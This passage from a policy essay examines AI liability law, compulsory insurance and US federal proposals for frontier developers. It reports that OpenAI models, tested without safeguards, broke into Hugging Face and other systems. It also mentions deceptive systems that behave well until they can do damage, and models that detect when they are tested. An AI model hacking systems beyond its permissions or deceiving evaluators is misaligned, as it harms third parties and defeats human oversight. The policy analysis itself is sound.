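Under current American law, punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and judges are reluctant to approve an award many times larger than the actual harm. Here the award would be 200 times larger. Weil thinks state courts have the power to change these rules but legislatures are more likely to do so. Developers would also know about a legislated rule in advance, which matters because they change their behaviour when they expect to pay.

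A jury would also have to choose the 0.2% figure. If it chose 0.02%, the punitive damages would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. This is a good answer to people who prefer licensing, since officials deciding on a licence have to judge the same risk with less evidence, but it is less useful to a developer trying to predict what it might owe.

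Another difficulty is that a $2 billion award makes the developer bear the whole $2 billion risk only if the near miss was certain to happen and reach court. If the chance was 10%, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect in advance. At 1%, it would have to be $200 billion, four times what the $50 billion company is worth, so the developer becomes judgment-proof again when near misses are rare.

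Weil accepts that his plan works badly if there are few warning shots. He also worries that companies will eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. He would therefore base the extra damages on how much the precautions against the small accident also protect against the large one. In the clinical trial, better checks for deception would probably help prevent both. Bengio worries most about a system clever enough to behave well until it could do real damage, and such a system might never produce a near miss.

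### Whether lawsuits can replace licences

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell gave a general four-part test for choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether companies or officials know more about the danger, whether companies could pay for all the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that developers know their models better than officials do, and the threat of damages lets them choose the cheapest effective precautions. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that liability needs less political agreement than regulation, because developers pay large sums only if the disputed dangers turn out to be real. People who doubt the dangers could therefore support the same rule as people who fear them. However, developers may know little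 more than regulators about the least understood dangers.

As explained above, a defendant's inability to pay is a strong reason for regulation. So is the chance that the defendant will escape a lawsuit. A victim may not know that a model was involved, may be unable to prove it, or may have business reasons not to sue. The culprit may also be abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that it is practical.

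Lawsuits are usually cheaper to run than regulation, because courts act only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. The saving is small at the frontier, where there are only a handful of developers, and examining their models would cost very little compared with a $1 trillion loss.

By these tests, lawsuits are appropriate for the ordinary harms of AI, such as bad medical advice or a faulty agent that deletes a customer's files. The losses are limited, the victims usually know who supplied the product, and officials could never write a rule for every case. For catastrophes, liability can only supplement a licence. Shavell's mathematical companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators make mistakes when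 they lack information, and companies take too little care when they may not be sued or be able to pay.

In the United States, companies can face lawsuits over drugs that regulators have approved. An article in Lawfare recommends the same combination of regulatory approval and liability for AI. This would give a developer a reason to report a danger that officials had missed, because it could still be sued after approval.

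Weil still wants liability at the centre, with other measures filling the gaps. He was replying to an article by Ramakrishnan, Markus Anderljung and Matthew van der Merwe, who thought lawsuits should mainly fill gaps until there was proper regulation. They disagree less than this suggests, because Weil also favours requiring companies to have insurance or enough capital before they deploy a dangerous model, and says that open-weight models may need direct regulation. A developer that couldn't meet his financial requirement would be barred from deploying its model, as it would be if officials refused it a licence.

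### Misuse, open weights and research

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts placed the main responsibility for most AI risks on the developers of general-purpose models and on governments and standards bodies. Many developers would say that a criminal should answer for a crime, even if he used their model. The law usually takes this view of tools, so a shop that sells kitchen knives does not pay for stabbings. A practical reason to hold AI developers responsible is that a terrorist may be dead, unknown or penniless, while the developer can add safeguards before the terrorist signs up.

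A court can hold both the criminal and the developer liable for the same harm, so the better question is how much the developer should have done to prevent it. Strict liability would make developers pay for crimes that no sensible safeguard could have stopped, and Ramakrishnan's worry about lost benefits is most convincing in those cases. A negligence standard would therefore be reasonable when someone misuses a model that works as intended, with a stricter rule when the model itself malfunctions.

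Developers of open-weight models can also argue that they don't control what people do to a model after downloading it. But they do control whether to publish it, and they can test beforehand what happens when someone removes the safeguards. Researchers cheaply removed Llama 2's safeguards in 2023, so a developer could hardly call such changes unforeseeable. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that giving a model away should not make its developer immune from liability either. Courts have largely abandoned a similar immunity for charities, which must now take reasonable care like anyone else.

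Lawsuits cannot address some effects of publishing a model. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases something harmful. No court would make Meta pay for that harm, so Weil thinks open release may need its own rules. A volunteer group that publishes an altered model may also lack the money to pay damages.

Critics also fear that litigation would slow research. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* warns that liability could bring the dynamism of American software "to a dramatic halt", partly because it is hard to say what standard of care applies to writing it. This uncertainty can discourage useful work as well as reckless work. Weil and Arnold think the danger of excessive litigation is smallest for extreme harms, because these are rare and easy to recognise. The danger is greater in fields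 such as health care, where people are often injured even when everyone has been careful. Weil and Arnold would let developers and business customers divide the risk by contract, but not at the expense of outsiders. This is a good case for limiting strict liability to severe harm to third parties.

More troubling, liability can discourage safety research. If a developer's scientist writes a memo about a new danger, a victim's lawyer can later use it to prove that the company foresaw the harm, while a company that never looked for the danger has no such memo. Ramakrishnan thinks that no change to the liability rules can adequately solve this problem, and calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse". He proposes prior regulation, in which officials or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate the risks. This strengthens the case for compulsory audits, because a company that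 must run a test can't protect itself by avoiding it.

### The state suits of October 2026

Most claims against developers so far concern harm to individuals. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* reports that the eight suits share lawyers and much of their text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June (Florida Attorney General, 2026).

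The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent. The courts have yet to decide these claims. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The allegations may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

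These cases rest largely on consumer protection law, which suits the states because they can focus on what OpenAI told its customers. That law is less useful against catastrophic risk, because a developer that made no promises about safety would give the states less to sue over, even if its models were more dangerous.

The states' lawsuits extend to loss of control. The states argue that harm to the public from rogue agents was foreseeable, which is close to the test Bengio signed on to in 2023. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents, and Idaho refers in its complaint to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Florida went furthest in September by asking a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology, according to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*. If the court agreed, a judge would be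 doing part of a licensing authority's job without the authority's technical staff.

Such suits can be expensive. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and improve child safety on its platforms to settle claims from nearly every state. That is enough to change how a company treats a common harm, but it is less than 2% of the $1 trillion loss in the example above.

### Who owes what after the test incidents

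The break-ins of summer 2026 came closer to the danger Bengio had described. Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking abilities without the usual safeguards, according to Clyde & Co's *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026). By the end of July there were at least four known breaches, Porcaro (2026) writes in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*.

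OpenAI may not be criminally liable. To convict someone under the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to break in. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not expect charges under the statute as it stands. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate that the reports on the incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks only the first company to which this happened could plead that it did not know a model might do it.

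If Hugging Face sued OpenAI for negligence, causation would be unusually simple to prove, because OpenAI has admitted that its models caused the incident. The missing safeguards also support a finding of breach, and the argument for breach would be stronger in any later incident. Duty could be the obstacle, since the losses were stolen data and the cost of responding, not physical injury. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) mentions a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials, so the damages might also be modest.

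It is unclear whether strict liability would help. Product liability fits badly because OpenAI was testing the models itself and had not sold them. Porcaro, who teaches at Duke Law School, argues that courts should treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, since some risk to computer systems remains whatever precautions developers take. He concedes that courts have traditionally applied strict liability for such activities to physical harm, but he thinks they could extend it, especially where a hack leads to injury or property damage, or that state legislatures could do so.

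Under a California law in force since January 2026, a developer cannot defend itself by arguing that its AI system "autonomously caused the harm". The law does not create strict liability, so a victim still has to prove the rest of the case. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

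Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a non-profit law group, relied on the Californian law when it sued OpenAI on 29 September. It wants a court to forbid the company from accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The group must show that it was itself injured, and it points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident, which is a weak basis for a case about a break-in at another company.

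Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, has not sued OpenAI. Its chief executive instead asked the company for greater transparency and $100 million in computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). This is the escape from suit that Shavell described. It also leaves Weil's remedy untested, although the incident looks like the kind of near miss he had in mind. If a jury found that the tests had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, his method would add $100 million to the damages. The non-profit's suit seeks no damages, so the court will not have to put a dollar value on that risk even if the non-profit wins.

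## Compulsory insurance

Bengio would require frontier AI developers to buy insurance, because an insurer has to price the risk of a catastrophe before it sells a policy, whereas a court can decide a case without doing so. The Financial Times reported the idea in early November 2025 under the headline "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance, says Yoshua Bengio". According to the subheading, he wanted governments to make technology groups cover catastrophic outcomes and fund safety research.

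Bengio linked to the article on Bluesky on 6 November, but his own words were milder than the headline. He thought liability insurance could be an excellent market-based incentive for safety and accountability, and called it "an option worth considering". In an interview the following June, *AI Scientist Bengio on Engineering Safer Agents* (2026), he hoped that governments, the public or insurers would press companies to spend more on safety. By his Security Council speech that September, he wanted governments to require the insurance.

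Bengio reasons that an insurer has its own money at stake. It loses money on claims if it underestimates the danger, and it can lose customers to a cheaper rival if it exaggerates. A developer that wants to release a model has no such reason to estimate the danger honestly. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that can't lose more than it owns gains little by insuring against larger losses. The developer most willing to race ahead is also likely to underestimate the risk most, so it would be the last to buy cover voluntarily.

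### What a premium changes

Take again the developer worth $50 billion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. Suppose the law makes it carry $400 billion of cover. To break even, before any profit or running costs, the insurer must charge

0.001 × $400 billion = $400 million a year

Now suppose a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve the risk. The break-even premium falls to $200 million, so the developer saves $200 million by spending $100 million. Without insurance, the same safeguard would save the developer only

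0.0005 × $50 billion = $25 million a year

and it would not buy it.

This works only if the insurer can tell that the safeguard is in place and lowers the premium to match. If it charged $400 million regardless, the developer would save nothing on the insured loss by being careful. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else is paying. In the example, the insurer has to lower the premium by at least half of the safeguard's true value before the premium saving alone makes the safeguard worth buying.

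The size of the policy matters just as much. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) estimates that even the best-insured companies hold no more than about $20 billion of liability and property cover in total, and treats this as the most that commercial insurers can provide. The whole American property and casualty industry has a surplus of about $1.1 trillion to pay unexpected claims, so one $400 billion policy would tie up more than a third of it.

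| Compulsory cover | Break-even premium per year | Premium saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $2 million | $1 million |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million |
| $200 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| $400 billion | $400 million | $200 million |

The developer's own assets are still at risk above the policy limit, which can increase each saving by as much as $25 million. Even so, with $20 billion of cover the safeguard would save the developer about $35 million, well short of its cost. At fair prices, even the largest policy that insurers are likely to sell would not give this developer enough financial reason to adopt the safeguard.

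Actual prices would be much higher, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty. Trout expects premiums of 6–10% of the policy limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI cover, based on conversations with insurers, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At 6–10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. If the insurer halved the price in return for the safeguard, the developer would save $60 million to $100 million, or up to $125 million counting the lower risk to its own assets. The $100 million safeguard would then roughly pay for itself. But an insurer that charges so much because it doesn't understand the risk may not trust the evidence that a safeguard has halved it.

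Trout himself doubts that a developer's inability to pay is the main problem. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much the same even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition for customers and the founders' optimism matter more. Each company also bears the full cost of its safety research while its rivals share the benefit. He wants insurers involved mainly because they could inspect developers, set conditions and pay for research that helps the whole industry.

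### The nuclear precedent

The model for "nuclear-style" insurance is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress passed when private insurers would not cover nuclear power stations. It divides the cost of an accident into layers. Since 2024, the operator of a large American plant has had to buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. These are called retrospective payments because they fall due only after an accident. With about 95 reactors, the shared layer comes to

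95 × $158 million ≈ $15 billion

The two layers together provide about $15.5 billion, or slightly over $16 billion with a surcharge for legal costs. The money would arrive slowly, because operators need not pay more than about $25 million per reactor per year.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which uses civilian nuclear power as a model for frontier AI, describes the cap on nuclear liability as the most insurance available to the industry. If damage exceeded the cap, Congress has committed to reviewing the accident and taking whatever action it thinks necessary to compensate the victims. Nobody knows how well this would work, because no accident has yet triggered even the shared layer of insurance. Insurers paid the claims from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident out of the private layer.

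The arrangement gives outsiders a financial interest in how each plant is run. American Nuclear Insurers, a joint venture of insurance companies that provides the private layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and bases premiums partly on what its inspectors find. Operators also have a reason to care about safety at one another's plants, because each would help pay for an accident at another's.

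Frontier AI has far fewer companies than the nuclear industry to share a loss. Half a dozen developers could raise $15 billion if each paid $2.5 billion, which the largest could afford. To raise $400 billion, each would have to pay about $67 billion. A shared layer of insurance like the nuclear industry's is therefore realistic for AI at roughly $15 billion, but not at the size of the catastrophes that worry Bengio.

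### Who pays above the cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting the nuclear rules for frontier AI developers. They would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. A legislature might define these by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure or the target, such as a power grid. Liability would be strict, and victims could sue only the developer, even if a customer or a cloud company had contributed. Insurers could then commit all their capacity to one policy instead of keeping money back for several lawsuits over the same event. Developers would have to carry insurance, and a cap would limit what they owed.

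The cap amounts to a public subsidy. Trout suggests that liability much above $200 billion would not make developers any more careful. If the cap stood at that level, the expected loss above it in the earlier example would be

0.001 × ($1,000 billion − $200 billion) = $800 million a year

Victims would bear this cost, or taxpayers would if the government compensated the victims. The developer could ignore four-fifths of the risk when pricing its product. A cap of $16 billion, as in nuclear power, would leave out more than 98% of the risk.

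Trout defends the cap by arguing that bankruptcy already acts as one. The $50 billion company bears only 5% of the risk today, and under his scheme it would pay to insure 20%. This is an improvement only if the cap is well above what the company could pay by itself, as Trout recommends. For a developer worth $500 billion, a $200 billion cap would reduce its exposure by more than half. A legislature could avoid this by setting the cap separately for each company or by excluding the largest from its protection.

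The government could also charge for the subsidy. In a companion paper, Trout (2024) proposes that developers above a compute threshold pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run. Independent experts would compete to forecast the cost of possible disasters, and the fees would help pay for safety research. In the paper's example, a fair charge would be $800 million a year. Price-Anderson has a modest version of this, since operators have paid the government fees for its protection.

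Such a fee would make explicit a commitment the government may already have. Trout argues that the government can't credibly promise to leave disaster victims without help or to let a critical industry collapse, and developers may be counting on this. In September 2026, however, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told AI companies that the government would not be their "liability shield", which he said would benefit them at the public's expense (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Fortune). Bessent can't bind whoever is in office after a catastrophe. If a later government would pay anyway, taxpayers are better off having collected a premium first.

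### Insurers move away

While Bengio was asking governments to make insurance compulsory for frontier AI developers, insurers were trying to reduce their exposure to AI. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies. Josephine Wolff, who studies cyber insurance, told EconoFact in April 2026 that AI will affect almost every kind of risk insurers already cover, and that they have built their models on past behaviour, such as how people drive. Insurers were therefore asking whether to remove some AI risks from existing policies.

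Many older policies do not mention AI, so insurers may be covering AI losses that they never priced. That cover can end abruptly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Large building projects stalled because banks would not lend without this cover, and the government had to support the insurance market. A costly AI accident could have the same effect on businesses that depend on AI.

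Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS in September 2026, treats the exclusions as an economic problem as well as a safety one. When insurance works well, companies adopt good safeguards to get lower premiums, the safeguards become cheaper and better understood, and more companies feel able to use the technology. Exclusions break this cycle. Allen recommends a database of incidents that insurers could learn from and a government backstop modelled on Price-Anderson and introduced in stages.

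Several start-ups, including the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, now offer dedicated AI cover or help to price it. Their main customers are businesses worried that a chatbot or an agent will make an expensive mistake, which is a far smaller risk than a pandemic. OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover for their existing lawsuits, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

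A law requiring insurance that nobody sold would in effect ban frontier development. Trout expects the insurance market to fail somewhere above $500 million unless the government intervenes, and he regards halting AI because developers can't get insurance as a pyrrhic victory. Bengio might object less to a halt, since he already accepts that some systems may have to wait until someone can show that they are safe. But he presented insurance as a market incentive, which works only if insurers are willing to sell it.

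### Lessons from cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) make the most detailed case against relying on insurers. They accept that insurers could handle self-driving car crashes, which are frequent and hard to hide. But they expect insurance for chatbots, agents and catastrophic misuse to turn out like cyber insurance, which they say has done little to make companies more secure.

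Cyber insurers began with hardly any record of losses, because companies rarely had to report an attack and feared lawsuits if they disclosed one. The insurers' records then went out of date as attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. AI incidents are also often kept secret, and a victim of malicious software may never learn that a model wrote it.

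Trout replies that every new risk lacks a loss record at first, and that insurers can test an AI system cheaply, which they could never do with a reactor. He also says that nuclear insurers were roughly right when they estimated early on that serious incidents would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time put the figure at one in 20,000. The insurers' record is encouraging, but it rests on very few accidents. Reactors also run for decades with much the same design, whereas a developer may replace its best model within months, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

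In a review of four kinds of catastrophe, Trout found that insurers priced known dangers fairly well, even with poor data. The losses that ruined them came from events they had not considered, such as the September 11 attacks and the long business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic. He therefore wants insurers to work through disaster scenarios regularly, as the American terrorism insurance programme requires. Governments did not foresee those events either, which is a reason for insurers and officials to share their lists of possible disasters, but only a weak reason to prefer one group over the other.

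The second difficulty Schwarcz and Wolff identify is inspection. Cyber insurers usually rely on long questionnaires, which miss technical details such as how a company has set up its encryption. An insurer that asks for more information risks losing customers to a less demanding competitor. Most therefore set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security pays about the same. This is the flat premium from the earlier example, which gives the developer no reason to buy the safeguard.

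Cyber insurers have improved, according to Trout. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously, and they agree on some basic requirements, such as two-factor authentication. He adds that even a crude premium is somewhat useful if it rises with the scale of a company's operations, because the developer then pays something now for damage it might do later. That would discourage some reckless expansion. But Bengio's argument requires a careful developer to pay less than a careless one of the same size, and under a premium based only on scale they would pay the same.

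Businesses that rely on the same AI model share its faults, so a single fault could also lead to many claims at once. Fire insurers, by contrast, can spread their risk because a fire in one city doesn't start fires in others. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which spread through many companies' networks, cost about $10 billion worldwide, half of Trout's limit for a single company's cover. Insurers respond to such risks by selling small policies with high deductibles, and developers may then take the danger less seriously.

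The main difficulty for Bengio's case is that an insurer can cut its losses without preventing any harm. It pays only when its customer is liable, so spending on legal defense may save it more than spending on safety. After some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by the insurer have kept investigators from recording or sharing what went wrong, in case a victim used the findings in court, so the company learned less from the attack. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to use similar tactics and to demand safeguards that look good in a lawsuit.

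Trout agrees that this happens, and thinks only a change in the law can stop it. If a developer is liable regardless of fault, it gains little from hiding evidence of carelessness, and the insurer can save money only by preventing accidents. American states made employers liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Other things also changed in those years, but the example suggests that compulsory insurance fits better with strict liability than with negligence. Compulsory reporting would also help, and both sides support the reporting duties in California's SB 53.

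### A mandate that insurers could meet

These objections are strongest against a law that makes many companies carry a small amount of general AI insurance. Trout describes such a law and expects it to fail. With a requirement of about $100 million, several insurers would compete for business, exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to see what claims came in. The largest developers would use "pure captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive would formally satisfy the law, but it would be controlled by the company it is supposed to check.

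He would instead require a few frontier developers to each carry at least $2 billion in coverage for named catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. Insurers could not exclude these catastrophes, and developers could not use pure captives to meet the requirement. An ordinary insurer probably wouldn't offer this coverage alone, so he suggests that the government could push insurers into a joint pool like American Nuclear Insurers, or the developers could set up a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders.

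People in the AI insurance business have come to favour the mutual. Rajiv Dattani proposed one in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Lawfare, September 2026). It would enforce safety standards, pool members' research and have members review one another's incidents. Developers' staff understand frontier models better than any outside insurer does, so a mutual could draw on the expertise that Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers lack. Dattani co-founded AIUC, where Trout also now works, so both have a professional interest in a larger AI insurance market. Trout finished his research before he joined, and the company did not pay for it.

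Nuclear operators have shown that competitors can discipline one another. Members of their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. When one company's managers ignored its warnings, the institute went to the company's board and the government regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. But frontier AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, race each other to build new models every few months. A developer may be reluctant to show its rivals an incident report that reveals how its next model works, and may suspect them of using safety rules to hold it back. A mutual for AI developers would need independent inspectors who could keep each member's secrets from the others.

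Compulsory insurance would also need far more money than premiums could raise in its first years. Benjamin Gil Friedman suggests in Lawfare that when a developer causes more damage than it can pay for, the others should cover the rest. Each would pay a share set by a formula that estimates its riskiness from figures such as computing power and AI revenue. This resembles nuclear power's retrospective payments, and a developer could lower its share by taking fewer risks. But computing power and revenue measure a company's size more than its care, so a large, careful company could have to pay for damage caused by a small, reckless one.

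*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) combines shared liability, catastrophe bonds and a mutual. A developer that issues a catastrophe bond pays investors regular interest, and their money is held in a separate account. If a defined disaster happens, that money goes to compensation and the investors lose it. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a licence. Catastrophe bonds draw on much larger funds than the insurance industry has, but in other markets they supply only a small share of cover. Investors like earthquake bonds partly because earthquakes rarely cause stock markets to fall. An AI catastrophe might well do so, and investors would want more interest for taking that risk.

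### Losses beyond any policy

None of these arrangements could compensate for the worst outcomes. In Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, Gabriel Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $1 million per death, the damages would be $1 trillion, close to the entire surplus of American property and casualty insurers. Levine points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* (2025) that extinction would leave nobody to sue.

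Trout accepts that no company can insure against extinction, but he argues that the smaller catastrophes an insurer would try to prevent have some of the same causes. The insurer's inspections could therefore lower both risks, for example by leading developers to contain autonomous agents better. The argument is weaker for the patient, deceptive systems that worry Bengio most, because they would produce no claims for the insurer to learn from and might pass every inspection.

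People who sell AI insurance do not present it as sufficient. Rune Kvist, who runs AIUC, wants governments to take the lead on catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025). Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, told the same reporter that there was "no substitute to government regulation". Bengio asks for both insurance and licences, but the two would overlap more than he has acknowledged. If the law required cover that only one mutual or pool could provide, a developer rejected by that insurer could not operate. The insurer would then be making a licensing decision, so the law would need to give developers a right of appeal and let officials inspect the insurer too.

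## The United States federal government

Congress has debated most of Bengio's proposals since 2023, though it has rarely discussed compulsory insurance. By early December 2026, it had enacted none of them for frontier developers. Two presidents acted faster, one through an executive order and the other through a voluntary agreement, but both measures are less durable than a statute.

### The framework of September 2023

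Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the hearing at which Bengio testified, and Josh Hawley was the senior Republican. Six weeks later the two senators outlined a law in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). The law would have required companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body and get a licence from it. Licensing would therefore have extended well beyond frontier models.

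To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules, which fits Blumenthal's worry about industry capturing agencies. The body would also run a public database of models and serious incidents, whereas Hadfield and colleagues had wanted a confidential register.

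These conditions are easier to meet than Bengio's because they require a company to have the right programmes, while he came to want evidence that each system was safe. A company could test a model carefully, find a serious danger and still satisfy every condition in the outline, unless the oversight body added stricter ones.

The senators wanted victims to be able to sue AI companies for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms that courts recognise. Section 230 would not protect the companies. The outline did not specify whether liability would be strict or based on negligence, and did not mention insurance.

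Much of the framework matches what Bengio had asked for in July, but that is poor evidence that he influenced it. Blumenthal had named licences and audits as areas of agreement before Bengio spoke, and Sam Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency in May. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted news reports that the framework was expected to become a bill. The senators never introduced it as one, and their later bills included only parts of it.

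### A reporting duty that lasted less than 15 months

On 30 October 2023, without waiting for Congress, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110*, which directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until officials worked out better criteria, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³.

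Companies had to describe their current and planned training runs, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and hand over the results of red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where these were and how powerful they were. The threshold for a cluster was a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, at which it would reach the threshold for a model in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days

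At 40% of peak speed, a more realistic rate, it would take about a month. The order therefore gave officials some warning of who was able to train such a model, as well as who had said they planned to.

The order amounted to registration, but it gave the government no power to block a release. A company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day. Bengio called the order a start but pointed out that it imposed no controls on the models.

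The duty also had a weak legal basis. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished that rule when Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal the order, which they said hindered innovation. Trump revoked it that day, and federal officials lost their legal right to the reports well before the models they most needed to know about existed.

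### What the 2025 bills kept

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) proposed compulsory testing by the Department of Energy, which already runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Any developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights. Government testers would try to make the system misbehave, using methods at least as good as a sophisticated attacker's, and would give the developer a formal report.

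Deploying such a system without taking part would be illegal, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day, or about $30 million a month. A developer whose model earned $100 million a month could pay the minimum and still profit, so deterring it would depend on a court setting a much higher fine.

The bill sets no minimum standard that a model must meet before release, so a developer that cooperated fully and received a terrible report could still release its model. Licensing, the first item in the 2023 framework, appears in the bill only as something the energy secretary would have to consider. Within 360 days the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. The department would also prepare options, including nationalisation, in case superintelligence seemed likely.

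Testing first and deciding later is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody knows how to measure these risks. Anderljung and colleagues recommended something similar in 2023. But Congress would then have to pass a second law before anyone could block a release, and after more than three years it has not passed the first.

The bill also defines loss of control very broadly, to include any system that behaves contrary to its instructions or operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Read literally, that would cover a chatbot that answers in English when a user asks for French. A definition this broad does little harm in a programme that collects data, but it would be unworkable as a ground for refusing a licence.

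A more serious gap is that the ban on deployment would not apply to a model that a company tests or uses internally, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis that calls the bill a great first step, criticises it for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The energy secretary could ask a company about a training run it had begun, but would first have to find out about the run. OpenAI's model attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the ban would not have prevented the attack.

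The fixed threshold has also become outdated as training has become more efficient. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it. The secretary's plan for permanent oversight would have to account for these gains in efficiency. The secretary could also propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. This requirement protects companies from an overreaching official but makes the threshold very hard to correct.

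Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a separate bill on liability, the AI LEAD Act, the same week. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers in federal court over defective designs or missing warnings. Victims would no longer have to establish case by case that a chatbot is a product. The bill applies to AI systems generally, so it is aimed more at everyday injuries than at catastrophes.

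### Overriding the states

While Congress failed to agree on federal rules, some states wrote their own. The technology companies' allies in Washington tried to block these through pre-emption, the power of Congress to override state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

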